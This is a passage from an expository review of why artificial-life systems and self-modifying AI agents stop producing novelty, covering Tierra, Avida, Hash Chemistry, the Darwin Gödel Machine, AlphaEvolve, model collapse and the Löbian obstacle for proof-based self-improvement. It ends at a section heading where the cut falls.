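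The later courses were also hard enough that standard learning algorithms with the same amount of computation mostly failed when they trained on them directly. POET's walkers gained skills, such as bracing for a landing after a long fall, so function grew as well as the number of courses. But it grew within a single task, because every walker had the same body and the same goal of getting from left to right.

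### A representation that cannot grow

In Enhanced POET, the courses can become more complex, but the walkers' neural networks have a fixed size. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (Nasir, Beukman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether that fixed size becomes the next limit. It compared two sizes of fixed network with networks that could gain nodes and connections. The small fixed networks mastered the fewest courses. The larger ones, with two layers of 40 nodes, kept up at first but slowed after about 13,000 rounds, while the best version with growing networks continued at a steady rate.

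The evidence that a shortage of capacity explains this is mixed. The best growing networks generally had fewer nodes than the fixed ones, so the number of nodes cannot be the whole explanation. The growing networks also used a different training method and more computation, and they did well only with a good rule for moving walkers between courses. Each method had only two runs, because a run took between 50,000 and 200,000 processor hours.

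Letting programs grow longer doesn't ensure that they become more complex. Tierra's programs exceeded 23,000 instructions in one run that favoured large size, but Standish found no gain in complexity when they grew.

Alastair Channon's Geb provides a more direct test. Its organisms have neural networks and compete in a shared world without a goal set by the programmer. Channon claimed in 2001 that Geb showed unbounded creativity by Bedau's activity statistics. His later paper *Maximum Individual Complexity Is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019) reports that the complexity of the most complex individuals levelled off when he raised only the size of the world or only the permitted number of neurons, but kept increasing when he raised both together.

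Complexity in Geb rose slowly, with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower, according to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019). Each doubling of both limits therefore adds the same amount of complexity, and ten doublings require limits 1,024 times as high. Geb is the strongest case here for complexity that grows with the available resources, but a complexity score does not show whether the more complex organisms can do anything new.

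### Too few interactions, or too many

Organisms that interact create opportunities for each other, as Tierra's parasites did. Ray measured the effect by putting programs of 20 different sizes into one memory with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he added a parasite, 16 kinds, including the parasite, remained after 35 million instructions.

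Variety also depends on which organisms can affect each other. In Tierra, a successful new program can displace others anywhere in memory, so it quickly wipes out variety. In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown let each newborn program replace only a neighbour. Successful programs then spread more slowly, more old genotypes survived, and the population was less likely to get stuck.

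More interactions are not always better, however. Standish, in *Diversity Evolution*, describes EcoLab, a simulation of species that eat or compete with each other. There, the number of species D and the share C of possible links between them follow a simple limit:

D × C ≤ constant

The constant was about 8 in a typical run, so the world can hold about 80 species if each interacts with a tenth of the others, and about 800 if each interacts with a hundredth. When Standish biased mutations towards removing links, diversity grew without any apparent limit, which put EcoLab in class 4 of Bedau's scheme. But he had imposed this bias, and a new species in EcoLab is only a new set of numbers for growth, movement and interaction, so the number of species grew without new functions appearing.

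Hash Chemistry, a family of models developed by Hiroki Sayama and colleagues, reduces interaction to competition. In the latest version, patterns of coloured cells compete on a grid. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a practically random number, gives each pattern a score. The pattern with the higher score copies itself over the loser, with some errors. Patterns can be any size, and the number of possible patterns grows rapidly with size. With 1,000 cell types, there are 1,000 one-cell patterns, four million two-cell patterns and 20 billion three-cell patterns.

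In a July 2026 review, Horiguchi and Sayama used *Hash Chemistry* to test a second kind of contest, in which the winner depends on which two patterns meet. As in rock, paper, scissors, there need not be a best pattern overall. Runs produced the largest number of distinct patterns when about 40 per cent of contests worked this way. When all of them did, patterns stayed small and none became dominant, because no pattern was reliably better than the rest. Restricting contests to nearby patterns also helped, mainly by allowing larger patterns to evolve.

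### Too little computation

Perhaps artificial worlds are too small and their runs too short. Life on Earth has had billions of years and vastly more organisms. More computation helps in some cases. In Adami and Brown's experiments, a grid of 1,600 programs learned to add numbers more reliably than a grid of 400, and at lower mutation rates. In Geb, complexity kept rising only when the world grew along with the neuron limit.

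But the populations rewarded only for EQU tested more genotypes than the others and never evolved it. The original POET levelled off after a third of its rounds. More computation would have let both searches continue, but it would not have given the EQU populations useful intermediate steps or POET new kinds of obstacle.

In Hash Chemistry, more space led to a different kind of dead end. On grids 200 cells wide, patterns stayed at two or three cells. The number of distinct patterns kept rising throughout 20,000 steps, which is unsurprising given the billions of possible three-cell patterns. On grids at least 320 cells wide, at least half of the runs produced a giant pattern that spread over about 65 per cent of the grid and accounted for most of the copying.

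The giants won because their size got them into more contests, not because they scored better. Each contest begins by choosing two occupied cells at random, so a pattern that covers a tenth of those cells takes part in 19 per cent of contests (1 − 0.9²). Large patterns therefore get more chances to copy themselves. On the larger grids, average scores tended to fall as average size rose. Small grids had prevented giants only because their edges cut off growing patterns. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including on small grids. In Hash Chemistry, either the number of patterns or their size grew, depending on the grid, but their function did not, because the patterns do nothing except win contests.

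### Variation that mostly breaks things

*Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) proposes that mutations must typically offer paths from one viable organism to others. Ordinary machine code fails this requirement because almost any random change breaks the program. Ray therefore gave Tierra only 32 instructions, none containing numbers. Programs find a piece of code by matching a short pattern, much as molecules fit together, rather than by its exact address.

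These choices made evolution possible, but most mutations remained harmful. In Adami and Brown's version of Avida, more than 90 per cent of mutations produced non-viable programs. Populations in later experiments still evolved EQU, sometimes through a harmful mutation. Fragile code therefore makes improvements rarer but does not rule out complex ones. EcoLab reached its ceiling even though its mutations only change numbers and cannot make a program crash.

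Copying errors set a stricter limit on growth in Tierra. Ray's usual settings caused one error for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that rate, a program of 80 instructions has about 0.03 to 0.08 errors per offspring, and one of 1,400 has 0.6 to 1.4. Two populations died out soon after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400, and Ray suspected that they could no longer reproduce accurately. The programs could not evolve a lower error rate, as bacteria can by evolving better DNA repair, because Tierra's operating system sets the rate.

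### Foundation models as judges of novelty

To find worlds that produce more novelty, researchers need to recognize it. Counting the new patterns in Hash Chemistry treats them all as equally novel, and people cannot watch millions of simulations. For this task, some researchers now use foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of text or images and usable for many purposes.

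Kumar, Lu and colleagues used this approach in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). They mainly used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns images with similar content into similar lists of numbers. A simulation scored high for open-endedness if each new image it produced differed, by this measure, from all the earlier ones. The Game of Life, which people have studied for decades because of the variety it produces, ranked in the top 5 per cent of the 262,144 cellular automaton rules they tested.

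The ranking suggests that CLIP's judgement roughly agrees with people's. But CLIP learned from images on the internet, which may well have included pictures of the Game of Life. Visible difference grew in the high-scoring simulations over a limited run, but this may or may not reflect new function.

Language models can judge how interesting something is as well as how it looks. *OMNI* (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, uses one to choose learnable and interesting training tasks for an agent. This filters out tasks that differ only trivially from those the agent has mastered, such as collecting one more of the same object. Such a model would probably also reject the imaginary yeast strain whose clusters gain one cell a day. Horiguchi and Sayama also mention experiments in which words evolve and a language model decides which of two words is stronger. They propose that such models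 could replace the hash function. A hash gives similar patterns unrelated scores, so one pattern's win doesn't indicate how similar patterns will score. A language model would probably judge similar words similarly, so evolution could improve on a winning word through small changes.

What the model learned in training can also limit novelty, in a way that depends on the model's role. If the model generates the new tasks or organisms, its training limits what can appear at all. If it only scores them, the simulation may produce things unlike anything in the training data, but the search will keep only those that the model registers as different. For example, a program that has evolved a new way to copy itself may look exactly like its ancestor in an image, so CLIP would miss the change. CLIP might also give a high score to a change of texture that has no effect on how anything in the simulation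 works.

A model can also distinguish only finitely many kinds of image if it describes each image with a fixed-length list of numbers and counts two images as different only when their lists differ by some minimum amount. If each list were a direction on a circle and the minimum difference were 30 degrees, there would be room for 12 kinds. CLIP's lists contain hundreds of numbers, so its limit is far too high to matter in practice, and the more serious constraint is which differences between images the lists capture.

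Researchers could test for this by checking a sample of what the model discards. In a world like Avida, they could disable parts of an organism one at a time to find functions that the model failed to detect. They could also retrain the model on the simulation's own output. But if that output contains only what the old model kept, the new one may miss the same things.

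## How far do AI systems that modify themselves get?

In the artificial worlds described so far, random mutation or a simple algorithm supplied most of the variation. Newer systems use a language model instead, and in some of them the model edits the code that surrounds it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide such a system into a model and a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code. A language model only produces text, so it needs the scaffold to open files, run programs and respond to the results.

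An agent can change its scaffold or its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more stable. An agent might also change the procedure that produces these changes. It includes the instructions the agent follows when it edits itself and the outer loop, which chooses the versions to modify, test and keep.

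### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe the best-known system that rewrites its own scaffold. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead. It starts with one simple coding agent, built around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration has five steps:

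1. The outer loop picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, o1, usually reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The resulting child attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The outer loop adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

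If an agent has solved a share α of its tasks and has n working children, its chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores and the second favours agents with few children. Suppose agent A has solved 50 per cent of its tasks and has four working children, B has solved 30 per cent and has none, and C has solved 20 per cent and has one. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.024, so the outer loop picks A with a probability of 41 per cent, B with 49 per cent and C with 10 per cent. B is the most likely choice because it has not yet produced any working children to test.

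The researchers ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agents learned to view and edit part of a file, to attempt a task several times, and to have a model choose the best attempt. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

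The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad edit became the starting point for all later ones. With an archive, it could also reach better agents through worse ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents. These drops resemble the harmful mutation that came just before EQU in Avida.

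The case for self-modification is weaker than the table suggests. The version with a fixed editor and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000, so the full system used more than twice as much computation. It also produced a higher proportion of working children, with 51 per cent still able to edit code, compared with 33 per cent in each of the cheaper versions. The researchers report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where the full system averaged 40.7 per cent over three runs.

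Some improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the scaffold that had evolved on that benchmark, compared with 19.0 per cent with the original scaffold. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

Absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified are now a weaker measure of coding ability. OpenAI, which released the benchmark in 2024, stopped using it to measure frontier coding in February 2026. It audited 138 tasks that models had often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the benchmark's tasks had also appeared in frontier models' training data. These problems have less effect on comparisons between versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the versions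 used the same model.

### Are the edits better than random?

An agent that reads about its own failures could, in principle, direct its changes at them, which mutation cannot do. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tested this with the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The method follows Luria and Delbrück's experiment on whether bacterial mutations respond to the conditions that favour them. The outer loop picks one of the parent agent's failures at random and shows it to o1. If the edits address the failure shown, they should repair it more often than the parent's other failures.

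The edits that He could assess did not repair the failures that had prompted them more often than chance would predict. Of these 145 edits, 12 made the intended repair, while about 16 would have done so by chance. The test would probably have detected an advantage of eight percentage points, but it could have missed a small one. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks that parent and child had both attempted and broke about six.

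Selection can still turn such edits into steady progress. Suppose the true effects of ten edits to the same agent average zero, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, He's estimate for the main run. The best of the ten children will be about 10 points better than its parent on average, so three rounds would raise the score by about 30 points if the tests always identified the best child. In He's simulations of the actual runs, with noisy tests and edits that had no average benefit, the highest score was typically 51 per cent for the full system and 24 per cent without an archive. The real runs reached 50 and 23 per cent.

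The simulation shows that selection could have been enough, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, especially since He took its settings from the same runs. The test also misses improvements that help equally with all tasks, which matters because o1 was instructed to propose general improvements. For example, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. In addition, He found no sign that better agents made better edits, so the advantage over a fixed editor may come partly from producing more children that work.

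Feedback can also direct the edits that models make to their own instructions. In one experiment, small models revised their instructions after seeing either the failure they were meant to repair or a similar one. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair the failure when it had seen that failure rather than the similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the failure did not reliably improve scores on new questions.

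### Choosing better parents and sharing discoveries

An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, like the fitter lineage that lost out in one of Lenski's bacterial populations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) try to select directly for the ability to improve, by judging each agent on its own results combined with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A scores 50 per cent and its two children score 30 and 32, while B scores 40 and its children score 48 and 53. If all six agents attempted the same number of tasks, A's family averages 37 per cent and B's 47, so the system tends to favour B.

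*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that this system reached 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and beat earlier self-improving agents while using less processor time. Its developers also evolved an agent with the small model GPT-5-mini and then ran it with GPT-5 on a different set of tasks, where it matched the best verified results of human-designed agents. Selection for adaptability is much easier here than in nature, because the outer loop can return to an agent after its descendants have appeared.

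*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two branches may each discover a useful tool, but neither can acquire the other's. This resembles clonal interference in asexual bacteria. Group-Evolving Agents picks two parents at a time and gives both the records of what each has tried, so a child can combine discoveries from separate branches. Its best agent had eight of nine important tools, while the best agent from a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine had five. The four tools that agent lacked had all appeared in other branches.

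Weng and colleagues report a score of 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7 per cent for the system without sharing. The two figures probably come from different sets of tasks. The first is 355 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but the second matches no whole number out of 500 and does match 34 out of 60. Sharing probably still helped, since the fifth-best agents scored 58.3 per cent with it and 45.0 per cent without it, and both scores fit a set of 60 tasks. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3 per cent with sharing and 68.3 per cent without it. Each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000.

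Both systems also switched to a stronger language model two-thirds of the way through the SWE-bench runs. This doesn't favour either system, but it means self-modification produced only part of the rise from the starting score of 20 per cent. Differences between models make it hard to rank systems from separate studies. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* cites a later system that reached 78.3 per cent on 60 tasks with the newer model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

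### Can a method of improvement improve?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 diagnoses failures by following instructions that people wrote and the agents cannot change. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing its own code, but one that gets better at judging research papers won't necessarily. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines, in one editable program, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies both the task agent and itself.

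The researchers evolved these programs on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved meta agents and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each meta agent had 50 iterations to improve a task agent that initially scored zero.

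| Parts carried over from the earlier tasks | Median score after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Most of the benefit came from the meta agent, so an improvement method that had evolved on two tasks also worked on a third. Among other things, the evolved meta agents had learned to keep records of past scores and notes on what to try next. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two tasks gave no such benefit.

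The size of the improvement is partly misleading. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so any meta agent that fixed the format would have raised the score considerably. The head start also mostly disappeared in longer runs. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, programs that started with the evolved agents scored 0.64 and programs that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that a method for speeding up early progress can transfer, but it provides little evidence that the method leads to a higher final score or that improvement accelerates.

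Another group, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), applied the idea to designing optimization algorithms. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one agent writes the algorithms and another edits both agents' instructions. They report better results than existing algorithms on three kinds of optimization problem. Their work shows that the design is useful elsewhere, but it isn't a replication of the transfer experiment.

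### The fixed outer loop

People still decide how these systems select and test their agents:

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | scaffold | weights, diagnosis instructions, choice of parents, tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | scaffold | weights, choice of parents, tests |
| Group-Evolving Agents | scaffold, using other branches' experience | weights, choice of parents, tests |
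| Hyperagents | scaffold, including the editing procedure | weights, choice of parents in the main experiments, tests |

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their system cannot change how it selects and evaluates agents, and that its range of tasks is fixed. They kept these parts constant for stability and safety, although they report preliminary experiments in which agents changed how the system chose parents. They do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

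Some researchers have begun to change parts of the outer loop. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its search strategy by replaying records of earlier discoveries but does not change the coding agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) discusses the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluators together with its agents. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), its reviewer agent assesses work on Polyglot tasks before the full benchmark runs. The benchmark does not evolve, so the system still has a fixed standard.

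These runs are too short to establish whether progress would continue. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains tapered off quickly when the first agent made all the edits, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open what the full system would do beyond 80 iterations. In the Hyperagents experiments, evolved programs scored 0.63 on mathematics grading after 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent and 0.64 after 200 iterations with a changing one. This looks like a plateau, but it may be due to the task or the underlying model rather than the method of self-modification. A perfect score on a fixed benchmark would also end measurable progress, just as a program in Avida could earn no further rewards after performing all nine logic functions.

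### AlphaEvolve

A language model can also propose mutations to programs other than its own scaffold. A person gives Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) a starting program and a scoring function. The system then shows Gemini models some of the best programs so far, with their scores. The models propose changes, and the system runs and scores the new programs, storing promising ones for later prompts. It also keeps varied programs so that the search does not concentrate on one design too early.

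AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method for such matrices, which applies Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice, needed 49. Applied repeatedly to 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, the new method saves about 10 per cent of the multiplications. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

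AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average, and a faster version of a calculation used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. It therefore helped slightly to train the kind of model it runs on, but engineers connected the two processes, and a 1 per cent saving is far too small to cause rapid self-improvement.

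Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner later applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It recovered the best known results in most cases and improved several. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin's *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) rejects programs too similar to earlier ones before testing them. It found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only about 150 programs. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues also changed the model's weights while it worked on a single problem. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, this lowered the best known upper bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876.

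All these systems need an automatic score. Circle packing suits them because a computer can quickly check an arrangement and detect even a tiny improvement. Testing many scientific ideas requires a laboratory experiment or expert judgement, which makes thousands of trials slow or expensive. The score must also reward partial progress, as with EQU in Avida. If a program receives 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else, selection cannot favour a nearly complete proof over a useless one.

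### Networks that become worse at learning

A system that kept retraining itself would also face loss of plasticity, in which a neural network gradually becomes worse at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of picture. In one setting, its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear network's.

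This decline happens partly because some units in the network stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, ordinary training cannot change the unit's incoming weights, and it stays inactive. Other units come to duplicate each other, and large weights make each update less effective. Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to new random values. The network needs continual new variation, much as an evolving population needs mutation.

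Long training can also make language models harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared two versions of a model with about a billion weights, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on 3 trillion. After both were trained further to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did more than 2 per cent worse on several benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to weights that had become more sensitive to change, which is a different cause from the inactive units in Dohare's experiment.

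Learning new material can also make a system forget what it learned earlier. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its own training material and uses it to update its weights. After learning from a passage in this way, the model correctly answered 47.0 per cent of questions about it without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. But as the model learned from more passages, it forgot earlier ones.

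Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They show a model a worked example and train the same model to respond similarly without the example. Because the model learns from its own responses, its weights tend to change less than when it copies responses from another source. In their experiments, a model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones, though the sequence was far shorter than Dohare's 2,000 tasks.

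### Training on one's own output

A model that learns mainly from text it has written can lose rare information by chance. Suppose a word appears on average once in every 1,000 words, and each new model learns only from 1,000 words produced by the previous one. The word has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the first sample, and if it is, later models cannot recover it. The process is equivalent to genetic drift without mutation, and larger samples slow the loss but do not stop it.

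In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small language model, each only on text produced by the previous one. The models became steadily worse at predicting real text and eventually produced nonsense. Keeping 10 per cent of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that it matters whether new data replace the old. In a simple statistical model with equal amounts of data per generation, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

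1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times as large, however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is therefore ten times as large in the first case and at most 1.64 times as large in the second. Accumulation prevents runaway decline but does not ensure improvement. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues warn in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from benefiting from ever larger datasets.

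Checking the output before training on it is a better remedy where a reliable check exists, such as running a program or verifying a calculation. When the model does the checking, the check may fail as the problems become harder. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues had one copy of a model invent mathematics questions for another to solve, and treated its most common answer as correct. The model improved at first, but the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds.

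### Success that narrows the search

Reinforcement learning avoids some of these problems by rewarding a model for answers that pass a test. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. But this can reduce the variety of later attempts, much as a beneficial mutation removes other variants when it spreads through an asexual population.

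In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues reported that trained models did better than the original models with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 10 to 45 per cent. With 50 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one can solve only the first.

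Cui, Zhang and colleagues relate this loss of variety to a plateau in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They measured entropy, H, which is high when a model considers many possible next words and zero when it always chooses the same one. In their experiments, performance R closely followed

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and dataset. As entropy falls, performance rises, but it cannot exceed b − a, the value at H = 0. Most of the fall in entropy came from a small share of the words, and limiting the updates for those words let the models keep exploring and perform better.

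Longer training can also help if it preserves variety. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model for more than 2,000 steps. They penalized the model for moving too far from a reference version, which they periodically replaced with a more recent copy of the model. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed on every attempt, which is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning can only make existing abilities more reliable.

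Hu, Liu and colleagues report in *BroRL* (2025) that this model's progress also stalled, after about 3,000 steps, but resumed when the model made hundreds of attempts at each problem before every update. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 512.

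## Can a system tell whether a change to itself is an improvement?

The agents described so far keep changes that raise a test score, whereas the Gödel machine requires a proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs about the machine itself.

### Proof before change

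The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own initial code, the environment and the utility function u, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present code)

Once the machine has such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

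Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes any better replacement the search might find later. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The claim is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true, because consistent axioms can describe a memory chip that never fails, and a proof based on them may not hold for a real chip.

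Some changes are easy to justify in this way. Suppose the machine has a trillion steps left and spends half of them on one subroutine. A version of the subroutine that runs twice as fast would save 250 billion steps, and installing it takes a million. The proof doesn't have to establish the exact utility of either option, only that the saved time is worth more than the installation time. The faster machine can also go on searching, so it loses nothing by switching early.

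Such proofs are rarely available for more interesting changes. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful changes. Search time is a more practical problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and each program's share of the time shrinks exponentially with its length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰. Even if that program could write the proof in a single step, the search would take roughly 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps a second.

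It is also hard to give a Gödel machine the axioms it needs. To prove that a new prompt will make a coding agent more useful, the machine would need axioms from which it could derive how a language model with billions of weights will respond to requests nobody has made yet. The axioms can include probabilities, so the machine can accept a risky change, but it must be able to derive the odds. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Engineers adopt changes every day because of test results, without proof, which counts against Schmidhuber's reply that people cannot do much either if no proof of a change's usefulness exists.

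### Trusting a successor

A system that relies on proofs also has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any formal system T with enough arithmetic, and any statement P:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

A mathematician would readily accept that any statement the theory T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can prove anyway. If T could prove this for every S, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

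Suppose an agent takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same rule.

1. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor may be faster or more capable. It needs a general argument.
2. It knows that the successor will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe.
3. To conclude that b really is safe, it needs the statement "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
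4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it can already prove that b is safe. The agent therefore cannot establish it for all the actions the successor might take, unless T can prove that every one of them is safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. Their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* is about agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles.

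One way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker logic. If we add to T the axiom that everything T proves is true, an agent using the stronger system can approve a successor that uses T. But that successor cannot approve another one that uses T, so each generation needs a weaker system than the last. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that everything the system before it proves is true, can approve only ten generations of successors.

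Another way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. It uses several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

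Both approaches still face a more general problem. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. People who write a strong chess program face a milder form of this problem, because they can't predict its moves but have good reason to expect it to win.

The Löbian obstacle does not block every change. If new code produces exactly the same outputs as the old code, only sooner, the agent can prove this without deciding whether to trust proofs that nobody has found yet. It also does not affect the coding agents in the previous section, because they do not require proofs.

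### What no checker can do

No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Henry Rice published this result, known as Rice's theorem, in 1953.

No program can tell, for every proposed version of a system, whether it is at least as good as the current one, in the sense of solving every task the current one solves. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program Q, and propose a version that first runs Q and then behaves like the current version. This new version solves the same tasks, only later, if Q stops, and solves none if Q never stops. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved no program can do.

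Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a checker from giving correct answers about particular programs. A checker can also accept only the changes it can verify, although it will then reject some good ones. Time limits remove the problem. If a version has to solve each of 1,000 tasks within ten minutes, the complete test takes at most a week. Schmidhuber similarly points out that Rice's theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a Gödel machine will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

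A finite test can still be too large to run. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers as input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take almost 600 years. In practice, a self-modifying system has to test a sample and accept some risk of error.

### How many tests does an improvement need?

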